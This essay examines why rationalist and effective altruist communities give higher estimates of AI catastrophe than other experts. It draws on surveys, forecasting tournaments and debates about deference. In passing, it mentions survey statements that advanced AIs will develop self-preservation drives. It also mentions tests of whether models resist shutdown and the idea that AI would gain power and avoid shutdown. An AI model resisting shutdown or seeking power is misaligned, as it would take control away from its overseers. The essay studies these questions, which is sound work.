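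The organisers did not limit the question to AI. One respondent was thinking of a nuclear war resulting from technological change. In the 2022 tournament, experts' median for extinction from any cause was twice the AI experts' median for extinction from AI. The broader question might therefore explain a factor of about two, but not the whole gap between 25% and 5%. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad.

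The summit's attendees agreed more closely about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous the century would be. Half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a harder target, and the attendees had seen two more years of rapid progress. Still, one would expect such close agreement on a disputed forecast from people who read the same reports and talk to one another. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, although the correlation was weak.

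One critic accused the organisers of creating an echo chamber. The critic said they had chosen invitees partly because they already accepted a particular set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the most prominent advocates of those ideas, and then presented a poll of the attendees as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

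An organiser replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it. The published results also included a warning that the sample probably leaned towards people who were already convinced. But the organiser thought the memos had little effect, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them and because attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention.

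The reply deals with the memos better than with the invitations. The critic's main example was a set of memos about people using AI to seize power, a problem that 73% of respondents wanted the field to work on more. A reading list could easily change someone's priorities for the coming year, but it is less likely to change a p(doom) held for much longer. The choice of guests could affect every answer, though not necessarily in one direction. Another commenter said the organisers should have made sure to include several other groups, including academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have lowered the median, and MIRI's circle and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have raised it.

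### Published AI researchers

The largest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction dates from autumn 2023. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered payment for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. No later wave appears to have replaced this survey, since Kauk still used it as the human benchmark in November 2026.

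The wording of the question affected the researchers' estimates. Grace's team asked some of them how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or a similar disempowerment, and the median was 5%. The team asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

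*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports a widely quoted result from another question in the survey, that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. This can inflate estimates of unlikely events, because people may feel they should give every listed option some of the total. Some respondents may also have been thinking of an extremely bad outcome less severe than extinction.

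The low response rate is another weakness. Of those who responded, 38% gave an estimate of 10% or more. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from about 6%, if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, to about 91%, if they would all have given 10% or more. The true share is presumably far from either extreme. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, and Grace's team tried to limit this bias by revealing little about the questions before people agreed to take part. The 2022 wave also produced a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but only 17% of the people contacted responded, so both waves could share the same bias.

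Some of the 2023 respondents presumably belonged to the communities, so they are not a pure comparison group. But members could explain the 38% figure only if there were a very large number of them. If a tenth of the respondents were members and all of them gave estimates of at least 10%, about 31% of the others must have done so too. Many researchers who have never joined either community probably see a substantial risk, although they may have encountered the communities' arguments elsewhere.

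*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a smaller survey that looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded, about 10%, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ratings cannot be converted into a p(doom), but they help show where experts disagree.

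| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups gave similar ratings to the idea that advanced systems will try to preserve themselves. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch off a system that misbehaved. If this pattern holds more widely, safety researchers' higher estimates come more from pessimism about people's ability to control AI than from unusual beliefs about its goals.

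The sample is too small to establish that. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people if all 111 had stated their occupation. However, the occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, eight of them in safety, and the safety researchers' average ratings fit a group of seven. If one of those seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged, so their agreement may reflect one cohort's training.

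Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining power and avoiding shutdown would be useful to systems with very different goals. The figure was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with these concepts.

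Knowing a term that Yudkowsky coined is a reasonable sign that someone has encountered the rationalists' ideas, so this correlation fits the shared-prior explanation. But someone who was already worried about AI would be more likely to look up the literature. Just over three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who barely knew the vocabulary shared at least some of the concern.

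### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions in 2022, which makes its results easier to compare than those of separate surveys. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 169 participants. The 89 superforecasters had strong records on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a couple of years. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, while 15 studied long-term risks in general.

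The tournament had four stages. Participants first made private forecasts, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers combined the teams so that experts and superforecasters could debate. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants could win money for arguments that their teammates found useful. Because it was impractical to wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

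In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the AI rows, "experts" means the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
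| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The last row makes it unlikely that the experts exaggerated every small probability. The two groups agreed where past data gave them a firm starting point, but disagreed about dangers with no precedent, for which forecasters have to rely more on a prior.

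Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about AI's consequences than about how fast the technology would improve. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, both well before 2100. But AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year this century, while superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance. The forecasters most and least worried about AI also gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

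People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. They may share a general belief that civilisation is fragile. Effective altruism could have taught them this, since the movement has long treated these dangers as one subject. But people who already believe it also have more reason to join a movement that tries to protect civilisation.

### Four months without agreement

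Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other in the debate. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

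Persuasion may not explain even that small change. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a group's median can move because some people leave. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, considered this a big problem for measuring how much people had changed their minds. He was less worried about the final medians, because he thought the people who left would have changed their forecasts little if they had stayed.

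Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Someone who spends most of their time with worried people could easily make that mistake, but so could anyone who assumes others think as they do.

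People with very different priors can update correctly on weak evidence and still disagree, so stubbornness is not the only possible reason for the disagreement. The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants complained that they had to exchange written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous users, that replies took a week or more, and that some people made little effort.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* includes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, as it had been before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held this view,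 and he was unprepared to argue against it.

McCluskey's experience shows how a community can make it hard for a member to test an assumption. The superforecasters also had an assumption, that people who predict enormous effects from a new technology are usually wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* later reported that the two groups had nearly identical accuracy on short-range forecasts, so neither group's record settles whose assumption was better.

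Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After considering the tournament's results, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%, which was still several times the AI experts' median.

### Who were the tournament's experts?

The organisers recruited experts through groups that work on existential risk, university departments, research laboratories, blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts screened them for expertise. According to the tournament's report, the sample drew heavily from effective altruism. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

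In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger called the experts a convenience sample and said they were more associated with effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than people usually expect of experts. He would have preferred to draw them at random from a defined list, as Grace does with published authors.

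People who declined to take part may also have affected the results. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Their absence probably raised the superforecasters' estimates. Karger also suspected some of the most worried experts were too busy with work on preventing disasters to spend fifty hours on forecasts. Their absence would have lowered the experts' estimates. Either effect would make the measured gap narrower than the true one.

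The tournament's materials gave participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had used Carlsmith's six-step argument with their own numbers. The experts may well have anchored on the earlier estimates, many of which came from people with ties to effective altruism. But the superforecasters saw the same materials and started at 0.5%, so anchoring alone cannot explain why the groups differed.

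The experts also didn't just repeat the community's best-known estimates. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The tournament's AI experts gave a lower figure for extinction from AI, 3%, and its nuclear experts gave a higher one for extinction from nuclear war, 0.55%.

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%. When they showed these people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up they removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but the organisers had not tested this. If a list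 of examples can change an answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands, an eightfold gap between two groups could partly reflect how comfortable each is with very small numbers.

### How much could membership alone explain?

A hypothetical example shows how a panel's membership can affect its average. Suppose that, among both experts and superforecasters, effective altruists give an average p(doom) of 15% and everyone else gives an average of 2%, so expertise makes no difference. A panel that is 42% effective altruists would have an average of 0.42 × 15% + 0.58 × 2%, or about 7.5%. If only 9% of the panel were effective altruists, the average would be about 3.2%.

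In this example, the expert panel's estimate is more than twice the superforecasters' only because the organisers recruited different proportions of effective altruists to the two panels. The average among effective altruists is the same on both panels, as is the average among everyone else. A journalist who saw only the two panels' results might wrongly attribute the gap to expertise.

The tournament reported medians, which respond differently to the share of effective altruists on a panel. If every effective altruist in the example said 15% and everyone else said 2%, both panels would have a median of 2%, because effective altruists are a minority on each. Real estimates vary widely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the median is 10% among effective altruists and 0.5% among everyone else, and that about two-thirds of each group have odds within a factor of ten of their group's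 median. The median would then be about 1.7% on the panel with 42% effective altruists and about 0.6% on the panel with 9%.

In this version, the first panel's median is nearly three times the second's. The real experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', so membership could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. It could explain more if the effective altruists on the panels were even more worried, or if the other participants' estimates were more widely spread.

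The calculation also combines data from different groups. The 42% figure covers all 80 experts, including specialists in climate and nuclear weapons, while the 3% median comes from the AI specialists, whose share of effective altruists may have been higher or lower. Attending one meetup is also a poor measure of belief, since counting attenders would include a curious sceptic who went once but not someone who has read LessWrong for ten years without going to a meetup.

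Researchers could learn more than these headline medians show by comparing attenders with non-attenders in each group. If expert attenders and superforecaster attenders gave similar estimates, and non-attenders in the two groups did too, membership would explain most of the gap. If non-attending experts still gave much higher estimates than non-attending superforecasters, that difference would need another explanation, such as the experts' knowledge of AI or the kind of person who chooses to study disasters.

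In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe similar to the one in the tournament, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander suggested that this might be because Metaculus is especially popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. But for a catastrophe from AI, Metaculus forecasters gave 6%, half the figure from the tournament's AI experts, so a crowd with many rationalists doesn't always give the highest estimate.

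### A newer panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants gave separate estimates for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians.

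| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, without any assumption about the speed of progress. The panel's experts gave only 10%, even when assuming rapid progress. They may have been less worried because fewer of them came from the communities, because four years of experience with powerful systems had reassured them, or because a detailed scenario changed how they approached the question. The published medians are not broken down by community membership, so they don't show which of these explanations is right.

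This 10% is the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, not of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought such a disaster four times as likely as extinction. At the same ratio, the panel's figure would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction if progress is rapid.

Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts for a less extreme outcome. The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters therefore expect serious accidents and attacks involving AI, but think it much less likely that one would destroy humanity.

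### Influence or selection?

Taken together, the surveys make it very likely that people in these communities give higher estimates than other experts. The gap is too large and consistent for question wording alone to explain, but that doesn't mean the communities caused it.

If members of the rationalist community give higher estimates than other AI researchers, that alone does not show that the community raised them. A survey of a thousand researchers might find that the hundred who are members have a p(doom) of 15% and everyone else has 2%. The members could have started at 2% and been persuaded by the community's arguments. They could also have been at 15% already, joined to meet people who shared their worry, and heard nothing that changed their minds. Surveying a million people would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which explanation was right.

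The gap could also understate the communities' influence. Suppose their books and interviews had raised the estimates of researchers who never joined from 1% to 5%, while members' estimates rose from 1% to 25%. The gap would be 20 percentage points, even though members' estimates had risen by 24 points and non-members' by four.

Measurements before and after people encounter the ideas detect influence better. The Harvard event whose audience began with such high estimates was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event. The community's arguments can evidently raise people's stated estimates, at least briefly, even in an audience that was already unusually worried because of selection.

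The estimates that most need explaining are those of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of them for their p(doom). Bensinger's survey came closest because it included people at OpenAI and DeepMind, but only those who studied long-term risks. Grace's respondents included lab researchers who publish, but not the engineers who train and run AI systems without writing papers. Field's industry group had only 14 people.

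The public knows the estimates of lab employees who post them, tell reporters or resign in protest, and those people may be unusually worried or unusually willing to say so. A lab could quickly survey all its staff anonymously. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to find out how many people had declined to answer, and a company that had just warned investors of existential risks might not want the median estimate published.

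## How much do members defer to one another?

Rationalists and effective altruists say that they defer to one another about AI, and some have warned for years that they do it too much. Deferring means moving one's credence towards another person's because that person holds it. A newcomer who trusts a few very worried people can reach a high p(doom) this way without finding the arguments convincing. This might help explain why these communities give higher estimates than other experts, but no study has measured how large the effect is.

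Deference is often sensible, as when people take a doctor's advice. It becomes a problem when someone counts the resulting opinions as if each person had examined the evidence independently.

### Independent impressions

In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) asks members to keep track of two estimates. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence, setting aside other people's opinions. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to those opinions. Aird tries to say which one he is reporting, and to feel comfortable reporting his impression even when experts disagree, but he bases decisions on his all-things-considered view. Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar distinction, giving a lower figure in public than his own impression because his colleagues are less worried.

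The idea of an independent impression, the opinion people hold before they factor in everyone else's, is older than LessWrong. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias who regretted that there was no accepted term for it. Rationalists were therefore discussing the problem before the first known use of "p(doom)".

When people report only their all-things-considered views, the first speaker can have too much influence. Suppose Vera announces a p(doom) of 40%, while ninety-nine other people each privately think 4%. They speak in turn, and each announces the average of their own impression and all the figures they have heard so far. The second person says 22%, halfway between 40% and 4%. The third averages 40%, 22% and 4% and also gets 22%, as does everyone after that.

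A listener hears Vera say 40% and ninety-nine others say 22%, although the average of the hundred private impressions is only 4.4%. Because Vera's opinion makes up half of every later answer, the listener has in effect counted it dozens of times. If everyone had announced their private impressions, both the listener and the speakers could have averaged them correctly.

Aird's rule would not remove every source of false agreement. Under his definition, people can use others' reasons to form an independent impression, as long as they give no weight to the bare fact that others hold the belief. A hundred members convinced by the same essay would therefore all have independent impressions, even though they rely on one argument. One commenter on *Independent impressions* also doubted that people can keep the two estimates separate for long. Someone who has spent ten years among worried colleagues,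 for example, may no longer know what they would have thought alone.

### The case for modesty

Lewis (2017, *In defence of epistemic modesty*) wanted members to defer more. He argued that on almost any question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally competent person.

Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have the same information and are equally good at judging trees. An onlooker who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them, and over thousands of such disputes would do best by averaging their estimates, which here gives 60%. Adam should say 60% too. If he moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves seems decisive to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they are already part of his 80%.

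Lewis also asked people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" A member who thinks AI researchers play down the danger because their salaries depend on it would have to ask whether a job in AI safety and worried friends could distort their own judgement in the other direction.

He admitted that deference can lead to double counting and that a community in which everyone deferred would discover nothing. Much like Aird, he recommended that people publish their "credence by my lights" and act on their credence "all things considered".

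One reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn. The more weight each person gave to the crowd's average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. But individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the crowd about 78% of the weight. The simulation was unpublished and its results depended on its assumptions, but it suggests why asking people to defer less may not work. Deferring makes each person's guess more accurate, even though it slows the group's progress toward the right answer.

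Modest people must also decide whose opinions count. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether much more powerful explosives were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. On AI, a modest person who defers to the leaders of AI safety groups will give a much higher estimate than one who defers to published AI researchers or superforecasters. A newcomer who learns from the community which experts to trust could follow Lewis's advice and still end up with the community's estimate.

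### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) loosely describes this modesty as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person. Yudkowsky argues that how far to trust an institution depends on its incentives. An amateur should rarely expect to spot a wrong share price, because traders can make money by correcting it, whereas nobody can make money by correcting a central bank.

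Yudkowsky's main example, in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the Bank of Japan, whose policy some economics bloggers considered a costly blunder. A modest reader would look for reasons why the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its government debt. Yudkowsky rejects inventing excuses for authorities in this way. But he also warns against dismissing them too easily, as a careless reader does who rejects what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken, and he writes in *Living in an Inadequate World* that "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

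Lewis was unimpressed by the examples. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken his view of the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority, and that another example, a medical treatment, involved a single patient. Lewis credited the rationalists with one big win, on AI, and little else, and saw this record as support for modesty. A defender of Yudkowsky thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had an excellent record, and cited it as evidence against modesty.

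A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 explains part of the dispute. Two ideal Bayesians with the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If a rationalist and a sceptical AI researcher still disagree when their estimates are common knowledge, then either their priors differ or at least one of them is reasoning badly, but the theorem does not establish which of them should change their estimate.

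Yudkowsky's advice encourages people to trust outside authorities less, and effective altruists who give AI high priority tend to reject deference to mainstream experts. That doesn't mean they defer less to one another, since a reader who rejects the consensus of AI researchers on Yudkowsky's word is deferring to Yudkowsky instead.

### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote in "Death with Dignity" as though catastrophe were nearly certain. Two months later, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that new members were especially likely to defer to famous figures and to underestimate how much opinions varied.

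Garfinkel mostly left the arguments about AI aside and looked at Yudkowsky's record.

| Period | Yudkowsky's prediction or argument | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | Neither happened |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power could build an AI that rewrote its own code and soon took over the world | Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |
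| Early 2010s | The case for AI risk was close to decisive, and his credence in doom was around 50% | The case had large gaps and relied on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice support the case for AI risk | The theorems imply little about how real AI systems will behave |

Garfinkel's sixth example was that Yudkowsky had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these misses into account. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, noted that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first prediction, and gave himself a roughly 50% chance of later wanting to correct something in the essay. He estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century to be in the low to mid single digits, in percent.

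Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but downvoted the essay. He argued that anyone who opens up a new subject will get a lot wrong, while people who have made no big claims have no record of bad predictions. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his worldview substantial weight.

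Ngo also thought that Garfinkel's method would penalise people for stating their independent impressions, because someone who reports a blend of everyone's views will look better calibrated than someone who reports only their own. He warned that readers who reward this blending end up "deferring to people who are deferring to people who…"

Rohin Shah replied that the exact number matters to people who have to make decisions. Preventing an engineered pandemic would matter in only one future in 10,000 if AI were 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in half of futures if the risk were 50%. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, which would make it one future in twenty. A funder who adopted even that lower figure would have good reason to move a lot of money from pandemics to AI.

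During the exchange, Ngo raised his credence in Yudkowsky's worldview from about 10% to 15% or 20%. He thought his all-things-considered view was about the same, because deferring to Yudkowsky and deferring to the people who thought Yudkowsky was completely wrong cancelled each other out.

Garfinkel later posted a list of his mistakes in the essay. He conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had barely weighed Yudkowsky's misses against the obvious reasons to trust him, such as his long study of the subject. He wished he had presented the essay as some evidence about how reliable the estimates were, and had said that he chose the first examples that came to mind. After reading the comments, he also thought he might drop the example about rational choice, since Yudkowsky's argument could be read more charitably.

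Garfinkel stood by his claim that deference to Yudkowsky affects what many people believe. His best evidence was the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity". The post contained few new arguments, so readers must have been responding largely to Yudkowsky's loss of hope. But they could have felt shock or grief without changing their p(doom), and Garfinkel offered no before-and-after estimates to show a change. He also remembered learning about Bayes' theorem and cognitive bias from university classes and books before he encountered either community, so members who reason alike did not necessarily learn to do so from Yudkowsky.

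### Social pressure and missing arguments

The best-known complaint about social pressure comes from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who observed in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He suspected that leaders there treat high estimates as the rational ones, which gives people a social reason to be persuaded. He also pointed out that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to both true and false ideas.

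Nate Soares had argued that dividing the risk into a chain of steps, as Carlsmith did, makes the total too low. Sempere wanted to give this objection some weight, but the people around him seemed to expect him to accept it outright. He also quoted a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality and who said its workshops had a largely hidden aim of making people afraid of AI. Someone who had attended two of the workshops replied that neither had seemed dishonest.

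Sempere also worried about which arguments people write down. A person who finds the case for alarm convincing may spend years improving it. Someone who thinks it's nonsense will probably do something else, so nobody works out the best case against it. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where believers have far more full-time authors than their opponents. A fair-minded newcomer who defers to nobody can still be misled, because most of the careful writing is on one side.

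A commenter replied that people have been arguing about AI risk for so long that few major considerations can remain undiscovered. The commenter also thought that social pressure outside the community was stronger and pushed in the opposite direction. The idea of AI killing everyone had sounded like science fiction, and it took time and sympathetic company to consider it seriously. Both accounts could be true. Even if moving to the Bay Area changes people's estimates, that alone doesn't show whether their old or new surroundings distort their judgement. People who move there may also have been growing more worried already.

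Members who live elsewhere sometimes allow for this. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, whose estimate was about 5%, described deferring "at a discount" to experts with high estimates, partly because of worries like Sempere's. Such discounting could encourage experts to exaggerate so that everyone else ends up at the figure the experts think is right, although another commenter saw no sign of that. The same commenter suspected that many people say 5% to mean that they can't rule out a catastrophe.

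It is hard to know how large the discount should be. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a member predicted a median close to 5% for Bensinger's 2021 survey and planned to discount the answers, partly because MIRI's staff might be a quarter of the respondents. Only five of the 44 respondents identified themselves as MIRI researchers, but the median answer to one of the two questions was 30%. MIRI was evidently not the main reason for the high estimates.

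Sempere's own p(doom) was about 10%. He was arguing against figures of 80% or more, and a survey that classified everyone at 10% or above as worried would include him.

### Open disagreement

Members criticise one another in public, often at length and sometimes for prize money, as in the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy contests. Some contributors, such as Bates, give low estimates. Among later posts that link to Garfinkel's essay, "Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk" scored 206 points in readers' votes on the EA Forum, and "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" scored 110 on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded.

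Another post, "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong", scored 47 points on the EA Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. Rationalists may be less willing than effective altruists to hear Yudkowsky criticised, or they may have disliked the post's tone or found its arguments weak. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay was surprised that the forum's rules allowed it as written. Others answered that banning such essays would do more harm.

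These disputes make it implausible that members simply adopt Yudkowsky's number. They are weaker evidence against a shared starting point, because many participants still agree that the risk is serious. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters remarked that people in the community treat Garfinkel and Shah as sceptics, although both consider AI a very big deal. The people who write long posts are also the most likely to have formed their own views. Readers who defer have little reason to post, so an outsider browsing the forums would probably underestimate how many readers defer.

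One contributor to *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* says it is hard to think independently about alignment "without feeling like a fool", and encourages people to risk it anyway.

### Insularity and proposed remedies

Many AI safety researchers share funders, offices and friends. Transformer reports that some people in rationalist and effective altruist circles live with, date and socialise online only with one another. Donors close to effective altruism fund much of the non-profit research. The most prominent of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

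The isolation is partly a choice. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, wrote on LessWrong that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices. Outsiders can't examine reasons they have never heard, so they have to take the conclusions on trust or ignore them.

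Outsiders are partly responsible for the group's isolation, because for years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." This left a small group to check its own work, and its mistakes would be hard to catch regardless of who caused the isolation. University departments have since become more interested, and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. The newcomers may bring different assumptions or learn the existing ones from the same mentors.

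*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026, proposes eight principles for making the field's research easier to check. Researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failures, and label conjecture. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it and publish the critique alongside the paper. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit, or an external attempt to refute its main result. The sample was small, and one person did all the coding.

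These rules would do more for experiments than for p(doom) estimates, because a second team can repeat a test of whether a model resists shutdown but can't replicate somebody's 20% estimate of the chance of extinction. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers an easier remedy. It recommends that people who haven't formed their own view name the person they are relying on, and it suggests that discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same habit.

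### Asking people whom they defer to

The closest thing to a measurement is a small survey about timelines, meaning forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports which three sources 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong deferred to most in October 2022. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher known for a long report on timelines, each at least twice as often as any other source. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

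Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky often rely on similar assumptions, so Clarke also grouped them. Someone who defers to all three is consulting fewer independent sources than it seems. Some respondents also named less prominent people, who may themselves have been deferring to Cotra or Yudkowsky. Clarke could not trace these chains of deference from the survey, and did not ask how much weight respondents gave each source.

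The popularity of "myself" is hard to interpret. Clarke notes that respondents may have disagreed about how carefully a person must check an argument before the conclusion counts as their own. Members also admire independent thinking, and a commenter on *Deference on AI timelines* suggested that the results might show whom people *claim* to defer to. Aird's rule could make this worse by giving members another reason to be embarrassed about having no impression of their own. Anonymity would not entirely solve the problem, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack one.

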